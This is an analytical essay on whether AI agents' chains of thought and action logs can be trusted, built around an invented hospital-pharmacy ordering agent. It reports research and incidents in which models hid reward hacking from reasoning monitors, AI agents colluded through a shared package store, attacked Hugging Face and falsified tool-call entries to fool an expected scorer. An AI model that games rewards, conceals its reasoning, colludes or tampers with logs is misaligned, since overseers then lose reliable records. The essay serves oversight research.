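To separate these possibilities, they ran other tests on explanations that had failed the hint test. One replaced the whole chain of thought with three dots. If the answer then changed, it had depended at least partly on the text. Another made the model unlearn a single reasoning step and checked whether its answer changed. In some models, more than half of the explanations that had failed the hint test passed another test.

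Zaman and Srivastava also measured how much of the cue's effect went through the written reasoning. In an invented example, a model gives answer C a probability of 10% when it sees the question without the cue, followed by the reasoning it wrote without the cue. If the researchers add the cue but keep that reasoning, and C rises to 25%, the direct effect is 15 points. They then remove the cue and insert the reasoning the model wrote when the cue was present. If C is now 40%, the indirect effect is 30 points, even though that reasoning never mentions the professor. In their actual experiments, they found indirect effects in all three of their smaller models with the professor cue, and in several settings with two larger ones.

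This is good evidence that such text can play a part in the system's decisions. It is less helpful to someone reading a log, because a pharmacist who wants to know why the agent chose a supplier is missing the same fact whether the explanation is unfaithful or merely incomplete.

Sampling several explanations may recover some of the reasons that a single one leaves out. The chance that at least one of 16 explanations from gemma-3-4b-it would mention the professor cue was nearly 90%. Extra samples made little difference in the smaller models when the cue was hidden in the formatting or in data tags. An operator has only one transcript of the original decision, but an investigator could rerun the decision several times and compare the reasons given.

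The study used an inaccurate language model to detect whether an explanation mentioned the cue. Its precision was 36% and its recall was 31%, so most of the mentions it flagged were wrong and it missed most of the real ones. The researchers repeated two of their tests using only explanations without any of the cue's words, and those findings held.

### Correct answers with invalid working

Outside hint tests, it is hard to tell whether a long chain of thought is a valid argument, because nobody can check ordinary prose mechanically. *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) avoids this difficulty by using artificial school mathematics problems. Each problem describes linked quantities, such as the number of animals in a marsh and the number of organs in each animal. The quantities that each step should use are known, so a program can check the working line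 by line.

They trained small models from scratch on problems with up to 15 operations, always with valid working, then tested them on longer ones. The share of correct answers with invalid working was 0.5% at 15 operations, 7.5% at 20, and 31.6% (750 of 2,376) at 23. In just over half of those 750 cases, the working was readable and the arithmetic was right. The error could be found only by comparing the working with the problem, and was usually a step that used the wrong quantity. Sometimes the wrong quantity happens to equal the right one, as if the pharmacy's agent had read the stock of another medicine, which was also 80.

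In another experiment, the researchers trained a model on examples in which the first 30% of the sentences in the working were scrambled. The model still solved 75% of the 15-operation problems, compared with 25% for a model trained to answer without working. None of the first model's working passed the check. So text can help a model reach the right answer even if a person couldn't follow it as a derivation.

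Puduppully and colleagues caution against applying their figures to leading models, which are far larger and have learned from ordinary language. They also did not measure faithfulness, so invalid working might accurately reflect a muddled computation or hide a good one. The trend should still concern operators. The models' working was almost always valid on familiar problems but became unreliable as the problems grew harder, even though the models had no incentive to conceal anything. Reliable explanations of routine orders are therefore weak evidence that an agent's explanations of unusual orders, which investigators are most likely to read, are also reliable.

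### The reply from necessary reasoning

An account that is wrong in its details may still reveal misconduct. Scott Emmons and colleagues based their 2025 reply, *When Chain of Thought Is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*, on this point. As Barez and colleagues present the argument, a model that needs to write out its reasoning on hard tasks also needs to do so for harmful behaviour that takes real planning. In those cases, the written reasoning comes before the decision and helps to cause it.

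The hint test provides little evidence about such cases, because a model can copy a professor's answer without working anything out, and so doesn't need to mention the cue in its text. Suppose the pharmacy's agent has to compare six suppliers on price, delivery and reliability, and favours one for a reason the hospital forbids. It would probably have to write out much of the comparison. A monitor might find the forbidden reason there, even if the agent had misdescribed how it weighed the delivery times.

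This reply supports trusting an incriminating chain of thought more than an innocent one. Suppose a model acknowledges an improper influence in 25% of the cases where there was one, and mentions one by mistake in 1% of the cases where there wasn't. An acknowledgement then has a likelihood ratio of 0.25 ÷ 0.01 = 25, which is strong evidence of an influence. Silence has a ratio of 0.75 ÷ 0.99, or about 0.76, which is only weak evidence that there was no influence. If the model acknowledged 89.9% of influences, the best rate in Young's test, silence would have a ratio of about 0.10 and would be substantial evidence of no influence. If the argument from necessary reasoning is right, serious misconduct on hard tasks will be closer to this second case.

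The sceptics can answer that a model may need to produce the text even if it doesn't use the text's meaning. Barez and colleagues cite experiments in which meaningless filler, like a row of dots, helped models solve problems they had previously failed, apparently because it let them do more computation. The scrambled mathematics also supports this argument. However, the models that wrote scrambled working had learned to do so from scrambled examples, and filler helped most after special training, so neither result establishes that a model trained on ordinary language will plan in unreadable text.

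Some also object that faithfulness is too much to ask, since people misreport their reasons too. Barez and colleagues respond that in critical work, others can check a person's account against documents. They add that training can teach a model to state reasons that differ from its real ones, and that researchers may be able to examine a model's internal workings in a way that nobody can examine a doctor's thoughts.

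The two sides agree more about what operators should do than the titles of their papers suggest. Barez and colleagues recommend that people continue to use chains of thought for monitoring and communication, but not treat them as explanations without further checks. They also accept that faithfulness may vary by task. The two sides still disagree about how much harmful behaviour requires written reasoning, and whether the readable text will include the part of the reasoning that reveals it.

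### What would settle the matter

Gathering the missing evidence on reports of actions would take fairly ordinary work. People would have to check every important claim in a random sample of completion reports against the log, including reports that drew no complaint. The sample should extend beyond coding. Kraishan and Jitkajornwanich looked for a second field, but one public collection they examined recorded clicks and screen positions and nothing the agent had written.

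Stated reasons need to be tested with experiments on the tasks that operators actually delegate. An investigator who has kept the pharmacy agent's full transcript could rerun the order with one thing changed.

| Change | If the order changes | If the agent still orders 4,200 |
|---|---|---|
| The stock figure, from 80 to 620 | The figure influenced the order | Something else probably determined it |
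| The written line, from "600 a day" to "60 a day", with the same stock figure | The written reasoning influenced the order | The agent may have reached the quantity without the text |

The second change is harder to interpret. If the order stays the same, the model may have used the sentence the first time and reached the order another way the second time. If the order changes, the model may be behaving unpredictably because the edited text looks unlike anything it would write. Barez and colleagues would therefore add methods that trace the effect of each written step inside the model. These methods take a lot of computation, and the most detailed ones do not yet scale well to large models.

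The dispute over necessary reasoning could be tested more directly. Researchers could build tasks with a known improper shortcut and vary how many dependent steps it takes. They would compare how often monitors catch the shortcut with and without the chain of thought, at the same rate of false alarms. If detection rose towards 100% as the shortcut grew more complex, the sceptics' case would apply mainly to simple decisions. If models needed the text to take the shortcut but monitors still could not find it there, the reply to the sceptics would fail even in the cases it was meant to cover. The tasks would also have to be harder than those used to tune the monitor, because the mathematics models showed no sign of decline until the problems went beyond their training.

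Any answer would apply only to the model tested. In Chua and Evans's test, DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 59% of the cues, while DeepSeek-V3, from the same company but without the same reasoning training, acknowledged 7%. If a vendor replaces the model, the operator would have to repeat the tests.

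## What happens to the account under training pressure?

Even if a vendor keeps the same model, further training may make the hospital's earlier test results out of date. In the invented reward model, a penalty for suspicious records favoured the shortcut with the vague record. Experiments on language models have produced that outcome, but also milder ones, and much depends on how strong the training pressure is.

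### Penalties for suspicious reasoning

Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported the best-known experiment in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). They trained a model on programming problems using reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behavior earns reward. The model earned reward when its code passed a set of tests, and it sometimes found a way to pass them without writing code that worked. Its chain of thought often contained an explicit statement of this intention, so the researchers used a second model to check for such statements and reduced the reward when it found one.

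With modest optimisation, the penalty made the model cheat less and solve more problems properly. With more optimisation, the model still cheated at a significant rate, but its chain of thought no longer revealed its intention to cheat, and the monitor missed it.

*Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a smaller experiment of the same kind, in which researchers deliberately trained a model until it concealed its cheating so that they could later try to reverse the damage. The model cheated on 86.3% of its programming problems. A monitor reading its chain of thought flagged 1.4% of the cheating solutions and 2.9% of the others. A flag therefore had a likelihood ratio of 0.014 ÷ 0.029, or about 0.48, which means cheating was less common among the flagged solutions than among the rest.

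The amount of feedback matters even when nobody trains the model. Anthropic's April 2026 risk report on its model Claude Mythos Preview describes a test of the monitor the company uses on its training runs. Anthropic had the model rewrite records of known cheating to look less suspicious. After one attempt, the monitor still rated all of them as severe. When the model could see the monitor's reasoning and revise repeatedly, about 40% were rated below severe. Anthropic considers the second version of the test unrealistically harsh because it doesn't train its models against this monitor.

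These results don't establish how much pressure a vendor could safely apply to the pharmacy's agent. The limit probably depends on the model, the task and the length of training.

### Pressure from elsewhere in training

Rewarding only the final output, the obvious precaution, can still make a model's reasoning less revealing, including on tasks outside the training. *Chain-of-Thought Obfuscation Learned from Output Supervision Can Generalise to Unseen Tasks* (Nathaniel Mitrani Hadida and colleagues, 2026) reports this result. Supporters of monitoring had feared this feedback spillover.

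Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, suspects that such spillover already affects commercial models. In Redwood's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* (2026), he guesses that Anthropic's models write down much less of their reasoning than OpenAI's do. He thinks this is largely because the models don't sharply separate the space for reasoning from the space for the answer, so what they learn about one carries over to the other. No experiment in the article tests this.

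A model can also inherit the effects of training pressure on earlier models, so those effects may persist after a developer removes the pressure. Early in training, Mythos Preview learned from transcripts of earlier Claude models. Those models had learned from still earlier ones, some of which had an incentive to keep harmful content out of their reasoning.

Training documents can also affect how openly a model reasons. Haskins and colleagues (2026) trained a customer-support model on texts that taught it to conceal product defects, then on texts that described a monitor and its consequences. The model's reasoning became less open about the concealment, although no reward had depended on that reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* reports a reproduction of the experiment in which the model denied a defect in 55.6% of the cases where there was one. The monitor caught only 39.5% of those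 denials.

Rewarding brevity can weaken the record even when the model has no reason to conceal anything. In another experiment in the same paper, an open model, GPT-OSS-120B, received a higher reward for correct answers when its reasoning was shorter. A language model rated how complete and readable the reasoning was on a scale from 0 to 4. On difficult science questions, the average rating fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The loss is modest, but vendors have a strong incentive to train for brevity because shorter reasoning costs less to produce.

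### Accidental exposure at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic and OpenAI both try to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, and in 2026 both disclosed that they had sometimes failed. Anthropic's April report describes a technical error that gave the software calculating rewards access to the chain of thought in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement-learning episodes (individual attempts at a task). These episodes came from office work, the use of graphical interfaces and a small set of scientific and technical tasks. The same error had affected two earlier models, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic did not know whether the error had significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons, but considered some effect plausible.

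Redwood Research counted this as at least the second independent incident at the company. An earlier error had exposed less than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples, mostly near the end of training. The article estimates that someone could have noticed the larger error in a few hours, and that reading 100 random inputs to the reward software would probably have been enough. If the reader recognises every exposed case, the chance of finding at least one is:

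chance of finding the error = 1 − (1 − share of episodes exposed)^100

If an error affects 8% of training episodes, a random sample of 100 has an over 99.9% chance of including at least one affected episode. If it affects 0.01%, the chance is only about 1%, so a rare error calls for an automatic check. Redwood Research suggests changing only the chain of thought in many stored episodes and seeing whether the reward changes.

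Anthropic admitted that it had believed almost all the sources of exposure were gone, but further searching turned up others. *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), from the newsletter thezvi, quotes revised estimates from the company's August report, which covers several later models. According to thezvi, Anthropic now thinks the exposure substantially damaged Mythos Preview's monitorability, though it sees no sign that the reasoning became more unfaithful.

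OpenAI built a system to detect this kind of exposure, ran it on past training, found cases of its own, and published a report on them. Redwood Research had earlier praised OpenAI for apparently avoiding this mistake. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* (2026) examines the report. The affected grader, a language model that scores attempts, scored 1.5% of the attempts in training GPT-5.4 Thinking.

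| Model | Share exposed | What the share counts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | About 8% (April), 5.1% (August) | April: episodes in which reward software could see the reasoning. August: exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on |
| Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 | 2.7% | Exposed episodes that Anthropic trained on |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 1.4% | The same |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.27% | The same |
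| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.2% | The same |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 1.5% | Attempts scored by the affected grader |

These shares measure how often the reasoning could have affected the grader's scores. Even when the grader has access to the reasoning, its scores may not depend on it, and a few episodes can matter if the reasoning changes their scores a lot.

### OpenAI's conclusion and the outside review

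OpenAI concluded that the exposure was unlikely to have had substantial effects. It compared graders that could see the reasoning with graders that could not, and found no easily measured difference in the rewards. The monitorability score from Guan, Wang and colleagues' *Monitoring Monitorability* also stayed fairly constant through the affected stages of training. OpenAI repeated the training of another model, GPT-5.4 Instant, and found the score unaffected, but it did not repeat the training of GPT-5.4 Thinking.

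The reviewer at Redwood Research mostly agreed and wrote that the evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern about releasing the models. The remaining concern is about rare statements. Suppose that in 0.1% of the exposed attempts the model mentions an aim its developers would not want, and the grader marks it down only then. Training might teach the model to leave out such statements while hardly changing the rest of its reasoning, and therefore its average score.

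In that scenario, the grader penalises 0.1% of 1.5% of the attempts, or 15 in a million. The review mistakenly gives 150 in a million. The reviewer argues that even this small share of a commercial training run might amount to more training than almost any published experiment on the subject has used. The correct share is a tenth as large, and it is unclear whether the comparison still holds because OpenAI treats the size of its training runs as commercially sensitive.

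OpenAI also reported experiments that deliberately put pressure on the reasoning. Nearly all of these had more affected samples than any released model, and none substantially changed the features OpenAI measured, such as how confident the reasoning sounded. The reviewer replies that a rare admission may disappear at a different rate from a general tone, and would like OpenAI to test for that directly.

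The reviewer puts the chance of such suppression at roughly 3%. If it happened, the reasoning would probably still reveal a harmful action while the model was taking it. But the developers would lose earlier evidence of what the model was inclined to do, and they might pass the problem on to later models trained on this model's output. The reviewer adds that the report would not convince anyone who suspected OpenAI of choosing its evidence selectively.

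### Hidden reasoning and unnecessary reasoning

The larger declines that developers reported later in 2026 may have other causes. OpenAI found GPT-6 Astra substantially less monitorable than its earlier models. A model's reasoning can become less informative because the model leaves out something it has worked through, or because it no longer has to write that part down. Anthropic distinguishes the ability to keep from mentioning something ("secret keeping") from the ability to do a task without readable reasoning about it ("opaque reasoning").

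Anthropic's example is a model that has a secret code and instructions never to reveal it, even in its reasoning. The task is simple, but the model must control what it writes. In the pharmacy's order, by contrast, an agent with nothing to hide may never write "600 a day" because it can do such simple arithmetic without notes. A pharmacist looking for that line would find it missing whether the agent concealed it or didn't need to write it.

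Davies and Bearman quote OpenAI as reporting that the set of tasks Astra can complete without any chain of thought "is greatly expanded", and that Astra's control over its own reasoning is "substantially higher" than that of GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5 Thinking. OpenAI had earlier warned that if agents learn to reshape their reasoning when they know someone is monitoring it, evaluations could overestimate the agents' safety. A model's ability to reshape its reasoning doesn't show that it does so unprompted.

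Google DeepMind says that its newest model, Gemini 4 Argon, is "more challenging" to monitor than its past models. But it also describes the model's reasoning as legible, informative and free of spontaneous obfuscation. It found that Argon has no more control over its reasoning than Gemini 3.1 Pro does when the reasoning is the same length. If these findings are right, deliberate hiding is unlikely to explain the difficulty.

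The evidence on Anthropic's Mythos models is mixed. Mythos Preview could solve much harder mathematics problems with written reasoning than without it. It did equally well when Anthropic replaced its reasoning with a paraphrase, which suggests that the exact wording carried no hidden information. But in SHADE-Arena, a test in which a model has a secret side task and a monitor looks for it, the model succeeded unnoticed in 3.8% of long transcripts, up from about 0%. Anthropic later found slightly more control again in Mythos 5.1.

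Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* (2026) reports that tools for examining a model's internal workings indicated that Mythos Preview suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from behavioural testing, without writing this down. The model may not need to write out any steps to suspect a test, so the finding doesn't show that it was withholding anything. Someone who relied on the text would still have mistaken how the model behaves when it suspects a test for how it ordinarily behaves.

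Keeping the chain of thought out of the reward does little about a model that can reason without writing its steps down, either because it is more capable or because its design lets it do more between written words. Redwood Research thinks accidental training on reasoning mainly affects what a model writes when it doesn't need to, and has much less effect on what it can do without writing. Davies and Bearman describe a proposal from Greenblatt and colleagues that developers report "opaque serial depth", the length of the longest computation a model can do without readable intermediate steps. Operators could tell from a rise in that figure that a model can do more without writing, even if its written reasoning still looked normal.

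Poor reasoning text can also come from the examples a model learned from. Puduppully and colleagues trained one of their mathematics models on solution steps copied from unrelated problems. It answered 82% of familiar problems correctly, mostly the short ones, but never wrote valid steps. A low score for reasoning text at the end of training is therefore weak evidence of training pressure unless someone also measured the model at the start.

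### Training that improves the record

The opposing evidence comes from *Monitorability Is Trainable* (October 2026). Its method builds on the reward, described earlier, for reasoning that helps predict the output. For each task, the model makes several attempts, and the software calculates how probable each output would be after each of the reasoning texts. Leaving out an adjustment for the output's length, the reward is:

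reward = log(probability of the output after its own reasoning ÷ average probability of that output after all the reasoning texts)

Suppose the pharmacy's agent makes four attempts at its order. An order for 4,200 vials has a probability of 0.90 after the text "Use has risen to 600 a day" and 0.02 after each of the other three texts, which assume normal use. The average is 0.24, so the reward for the first text is log(0.90 ÷ 0.24), or about 1.3. If all four texts read "Routine demand", the order is equally probable after each, and the reward is 0.

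The training also focuses on the least informative reasoning, because improving texts that are already clear would raise the average without helping where a monitor is weakest. It penalises the model if a given text starts leading to different outputs, which discourages the model from predicting its outputs with a private code that no reader could follow.

The researchers applied this method to the programming model that had learned to conceal its cheating, with and without the penalty for changed meanings.

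| | Before | With the penalty | Without the penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solutions that cheat | 86.3% | 26.6% | 10.7% |
| Solutions that really work | 11.2% | 48.6% | 20.7% |
| Cheating solutions flagged | 1.4% | 37.4% | 54.5% |
| Other solutions flagged | 2.9% | 3.9% | 20.1% |
| Likelihood ratio of an alarm | 0.48 | 9.6 | 2.7 |

With the penalty, a flag was again strong evidence of cheating. Out of 1,000 solutions, the number that cheated without being flagged fell from about 850 to about 170. More of that drop came from less cheating than from better detection, since about 260 would have gone unflagged if the monitor had been no better at detecting cheating than before. The monitor still missed more than three in five of the remaining cheating solutions.

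In the customer-support experiment, false denials fell from 55.6% to 24.5% of the cases with a defect, and the monitor caught 93.1% of those that remained. For the model that had learned to be brief, the training reversed 56.3% of the drop in average rating on questions similar to those it had trained on, raising the rating from 3.48 to about 3.66, compared with the original 3.79. The model kept about 80% of its reduction in length.

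The main drawback is longer reasoning. On a set of ethical judgements, the average length of the reasoning with a misleading cue rose from about 35 to 78 sentences. The share of reasoning texts with at least one passage that measurably affected the answer rose from 24% to 32%, but the margins of error overlap, and such passages became rarer relative to the length. The hospital would have to read more to find a passage that affected the answer.

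### Behaviour outside the training tests

The gains shrank as the tests became less like the training. The brief model recovered 56.3% of its loss on similar science questions, 42.4% on a broader set of academic questions, and 23.6% on competition mathematics. Some of the improvement carried over, but an operator could not assume the full gain on a new kind of work.

The paper also reports better prediction of unsafe answers on three safety tests, using models whose reasoning had not been deliberately damaged. In the first test, one monitor's average accuracy across safe and unsafe answers rose from 63.8% to 74.6%. However, the researchers trained a separate model for each test and measured it on new questions from that test. This shows that the models had not simply memorised the questions, but it is weak evidence about conduct that nobody anticipated.

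The reward is also limited because it measures only whether the reasoning predicts the output. The statement "I will order 4,200 vials" predicts the output perfectly without mentioning the unchecked stock figure. The paper acknowledges that the extra information is useful only if it is relevant to what a monitor needs to know. An operator who wants the agent's reasons would therefore have to test for them separately.

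The researchers created all the damaged models for the purpose, and have not shown that the method would work on a failure that arose naturally in a stronger agent. They also checked whether the method made a model better at controlling its reasoning on the science questions, and found no meaningful increase after accounting for length. This is reassuring because a trained model might look more open while becoming better at choosing what to leave out.

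### Measurement during training

Finding out how training affects the account requires measuring the same model repeatedly while it trains, because a comparison between two finished models mixes the effects of training with those of size, design and data. OpenAI's second training run of GPT-5.4 Instant is closer to what is needed. If developers trained otherwise identical versions with and without exposed reasoning, a difference between them would be good evidence of the exposure's effect.

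All developers should use the same tests and the same monitor at every stage, because a better monitor could compensate for a poorer record and hide the decline. A common set of tests could build on OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), which introduces tests for studying how monitorability changes with reinforcement learning and with the amount of reasoning. Davies and Bearman avoid prescribing particular tests, partly because developers might train for them. Outside evaluators could reduce that risk by keeping their questions private. Anthropic follows a similar rule internally by not training against its main monitors and audits. When one of them finds a problem, Anthropic builds a separate test and repairs the problem using data different from both.

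The evaluators would also need to measure how well the model works without written reasoning and how well it omits information when told to. Together, the results could let them distinguish between explanations that they could not tell apart using a single monitorability score.

| Pattern during training | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Monitors catch less, and the model becomes better at leaving things out when told to | The model can hide more of its reasoning |
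| Monitors catch less, and the model solves more tasks without written reasoning | The model has less need to write |
| Monitors catch less only in the version whose reasoning reached the graders | The exposure weakened the record |
| Scores rise on the developer's tests but not on the evaluators' | The improvement is specific to the training tests |

A few hundred tests would still miss the rare statements that worried Redwood Research's reviewer. Suppose a model mentions an unwanted aim in 0.1% of transcripts early in training. If that rate stays the same, 300 later transcripts have about a 74% chance of containing no such statement, so finding none would tell evaluators very little. With 3,000 transcripts, the chance is about 5%. Evaluators would therefore have to search thousands of transcripts of ordinary work at each stage before finding none would suggest that the model had stopped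 mentioning the aim.

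## Can the record be kept out of the system's reach?

Searching thousands of transcripts works only if the system has not changed them. An AI agent that can run commands and edit files may also be able to reach the software that records its actions. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* suggests that agents had not managed to exploit such access by mid-2026. It describes 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against their users' intentions. METR scored each case for overreach (how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task) and deception (what it did to avoid detection or conceal its actions).

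In 25 cases the agent did both, and in five it took steps that could have fooled the user even on closer review. The agent took no effective steps in any case to disable a monitor or erase evidence from a transcript or other log. METR concludes that routine monitoring could have caught every case if someone had applied it. An agent might mislead a person who relied on its account, but the log still contained the evidence.

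The collection began as part of METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which assessed the risks of AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR took 18 cases from its own tests, choosing the most interesting of more than 100 solutions it judged to be cheating. Another 24 came from public documents, including 21 from Anthropic's system cards, and companies shared two anonymously. The 44 cases are therefore not a random sample, and even in a random sample of that size, finding no erasures would be compatible with a true rate of up to about 6.6%.

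The larger problem is that METR's collection might omit cases in which agents removed all the evidence. METR acknowledges that it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies missed or did not report. After the Hugging Face incident, it urged companies to track such cases systematically, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*.

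### A scorer that did not exist

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 is a harder case because many of the agents tried to change their records. They were taking ExploitGym, a security test in which an agent must use a specified flaw in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data called a flag. Some of the tasks appear impossible. OpenAI reports that 198 of the 898 tasks have not been solved by any model, and that 93% of the tasks the agents later discussed with each other were among those 198.

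OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated from one another, but the agents found that they could leave messages in a shared store of software packages. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), two of whom work at METR and the third at Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI examining the evidence. Their report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the main message board and about 700 of those joined the attack on Hugging Face.

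Within hours, the agents had worked out how to obtain flags without solving the tasks. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym, and inferred that an automated scorer would check their transcripts and reject any flag obtained this way. As far as Wijk and colleagues could tell, OpenAI ran no such check, so the agents could have earned a perfect score by submitting the flags they had. Instead, they spent days looking for ways to deceive the scorer they expected. They seem to have broken into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked.

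Earlier sections described how a record can lose value when it affects a system's reward. In this case, it was enough for the agents to believe that it did. Even if an operator keeps transcripts out of the scoring, agents may still try to improve them if they have read or guessed that transcripts are scored.

The agents left their chains of thought alone, although a scorer with the full transcript would have seen those too. One agent considered inventing a record of its work and wrote that the fake "could be detailed enough". Wijk and colleagues are not sure why the agents hid their actions but not their reasoning. They suggest that the agents may have learned in training not to worry about scorers reading their reasoning, since OpenAI tries not to train on it. That would be a reason to keep the chain of thought out of the reward, but they also think the agents may have got the idea from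 the ExploitGym paper.

### What the agents altered

In at least 20% of the about 1,300 transcripts the investigators reviewed, the agent expressed clear interest in altering its own transcript. The true share is probably higher, because the search program used a narrow definition of such interest. Looser searches, which also counted some other ways of tampering with the scorer, found around 50%.

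At least 96 transcripts, or about 7%, contained falsified tool calls. A reader could not tell from these entries which command had run or what it had returned. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. In one, the recorded command should have printed one word, but the recorded result was a different word that the agent had chosen for its test. The transcripts also still contained the agents' preparations and their reasoning about the tests.

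These entries were already false when the software wrote them, so a hash chain would have preserved them unchanged. In the pharmacy example, this would be like the log recording "stock read: 80" when the agent had actually sent an order.

Many agents also wanted to change existing entries, because they had seen a flag by improper means and thought the scorer would find where it first appeared. They could edit or delete some logs in their own working environment, and often did, though most understood that the scorer would probably not use these logs. The edits did not affect the transcripts that the investigators read, because a separate mechanism had produced them.

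| Record | What the investigators found | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Logs inside the agents' own environment | Agents edited and deleted them | Little, because the investigators did not rely on them |
| New tool-call entries in the transcripts | At least 96 transcripts contained false ones | Whether subtler cases escaped the search |
| Existing entries in the transcripts | No successful change | Whether a change succeeded without leaving a trace |
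| Chain of thought | No sign that agents manipulated it to fool the scorer | Whether a scan by another model would notice |
| Messages on the board | Some attempts to edit or delete, none successful | Whether agents changed any shortly before OpenAI made its copy |

Wijk and colleagues could not rule out a successful change to existing entries, because sufficiently thorough tampering might leave no trace in the transcript. Their search also missed some falsified tool calls that they knew about from other work, so 96 is a minimum. Between 13 and 19 July, after the period they examined, agents gained control of more of OpenAI's infrastructure, which might have given them new ways to reach the logs.

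The investigators still think a hidden success before 13 July is unlikely. The tests they found were crude, and making a change that removed all evidence of itself would have been much harder. If agents had managed that, the investigators would expect to see some attempts of intermediate difficulty, and they saw none. This argument is reasonable for these agents because they shared their progress on a common board. It would be weaker for a single agent working alone, which might make few failed attempts.

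Whenever the agents gave a reason for altering transcripts, it was to trick the automated scorer, not people. But elsewhere, some gave malicious changes to Hugging Face's code harmless-looking descriptions, and many reasoned about how to get past automated security checks. Across all the transcripts, the investigators found only three to six cases in which an agent considered alerting a person to what was happening, and none in which an agent tried to do so.

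METR's earlier finding still technically holds, since nobody has shown that an agent effectively erased evidence. But a few weeks after the collection of 44 cases, which contained no effective tampering with logs, dozens of agents were putting false entries into their transcripts.

### Tracing messages to their authors

Before drawing conclusions from the transcripts, Wijk and colleagues had to find out how much was missing. At first they had about 285, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. They could use the message board to check for missing transcripts, which the 285 alone could not reveal. Some agent must have written each message, so a complete set of transcripts would contain the action that wrote it.

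The investigators drew 100 messages at random and searched the transcripts for the messages' authors. They could trace only three of the 15 messages that concerned Hugging Face. OpenAI traced six in a more detailed search, and 25% when it repeated the test with about 300 such messages. The investigators had therefore been working with a minority of the relevant activity.

OpenAI then supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of which the investigators already had. It used a simpler selection rule, taking the ExploitGym runs from 7 to 13 July that contained the message board's address. With the larger set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 newly sampled messages to the exact action that wrote them. They matched another six to an agent but not to an action, mostly because that part of the transcript was missing, and could not match the last message to any agent.

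From this they concluded that the agents in their collection wrote well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts captured a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. Both figures are rough because the sample had only 100 messages. If outside agents had written 4.7% of all messages, there would still be a 5% chance that the sample included at most one of theirs. For the share traced to an exact action, the 95% confidence interval is about 86% to 97%.

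The hospital could likewise estimate how much the agent's log misses by picking 100 random orders from the wholesaler's book and looking for them in the log. Like the earlier comparison of invoices, this test cannot reveal actions that leave no entry in the second record. If an agent had attacked Hugging Face without posting on the board, checking the transcripts against the board would not have shown whether the transcripts missed the attack. Some agents communicated by other routes, although OpenAI estimates that this board carried at least 95% of the unsanctioned messages that passed through the package store.

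The second record may also have faults. Agents had administrator access to the machines that held the message board by 19 July, and OpenAI copied the board on 20 July. Wijk and colleagues think it unlikely that agents altered the messages in any important way, since they had little reason to. They could have been more confident with a copy from 13 July.

Names on the board did not prove authorship either, because any agent could post under any name. After a case of mistaken identity, agents began signing messages cryptographically, and at least 19 published keys. At least one agent seems to have acted on a signed message without checking the signature. The investigators did not need the signatures, because they could identify a message's author by finding the transcript that contained the action that wrote it.

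### Estimating gaps and rebuilding times

Some of the missing activity was lost when the agents' working environments restarted, because each restart removed the most recent stretch of the transcript. Wijk and colleagues used the number and length of these losses to estimate that restarts erased the record of 3% to 4% of what the agents did after finding the board. This fits the result of the tracing test, which also included transcripts that broke off early. Agreement between two methods based on different data is reassuring, but outsiders cannot repeat the calculation because OpenAI removed some of its details from the published report.

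Each transcript also had only an approximate start and end time, with no record of when the agent took each action. OpenAI said it could not reconstruct these times with the time and computing power available. Without them, the investigators could not easily establish which agent had made a discovery and which had copied it.

They rebuilt the times from moments when an agent happened to learn the time, such as when a server included it in a reply, and assumed that the steps in between were evenly spaced. Suppose a transcript shows 02:10 at step 40 and 02:20 at step 60. The method places step 50 at 02:15, even if the agent spent nine of those ten minutes waiting at step 41.

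To test this, the investigators hid known times one at a time and estimated each from its neighbours. In about 139,000 trials, the median error was about 12 seconds, and 99.8% of the estimates were within five minutes. The worst was about nine hours off. The test overstates the method's accuracy, because known times tend to occur close together and the long stretches without any are hardly tested. OpenAI therefore looked up the exact times of 20 actions, and the estimates for these were within a few minutes.

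That is good enough to follow an attack that lasted days, but it leaves some doubt about the order of events. One apparently falsified tool call seemed to predate the message board. The investigators now think the time was wrong, the transcript was out of order, or the agent had not falsified anything. A time beside each entry would have spared them most of this work. Errors this large would have made a log useless for investigating Knight Capital's 45 minutes of trading.

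### OpenAI's statement about its logs

OpenAI published its own report on the same day as Wijk and colleagues. OpenAI also describes models that tried to erase or change their outputs and message logs, but reports that none of the attempts it observed to manipulate records of tool use affected the logs that ultimately reach its graders or monitors. This may seem to conflict with the 96 transcripts that contain falsified tool calls.

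OpenAI's report covers more runs than the one by Wijk and colleagues. Wijk and colleagues examined evaluation runs, almost all from 7 to 13 July. OpenAI reviewed evaluation runs and also the training of the models involved, as part of a wider search through millions of attempts at tasks. But OpenAI says it analysed the evaluations too, so this difference can't by itself explain why Wijk and colleagues found false entries while OpenAI found no effect.

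It is less clear whether the two reports refer to the same logs. OpenAI's graders and monitors may read a record made where the agents could not influence it. If so, OpenAI's statement could be entirely correct, and the investigators would have been reading a less reliable version. Wijk and colleagues give some reason to doubt this, because they guess that if OpenAI had used a scorer to read transcripts, the scorer would have read ones like theirs.

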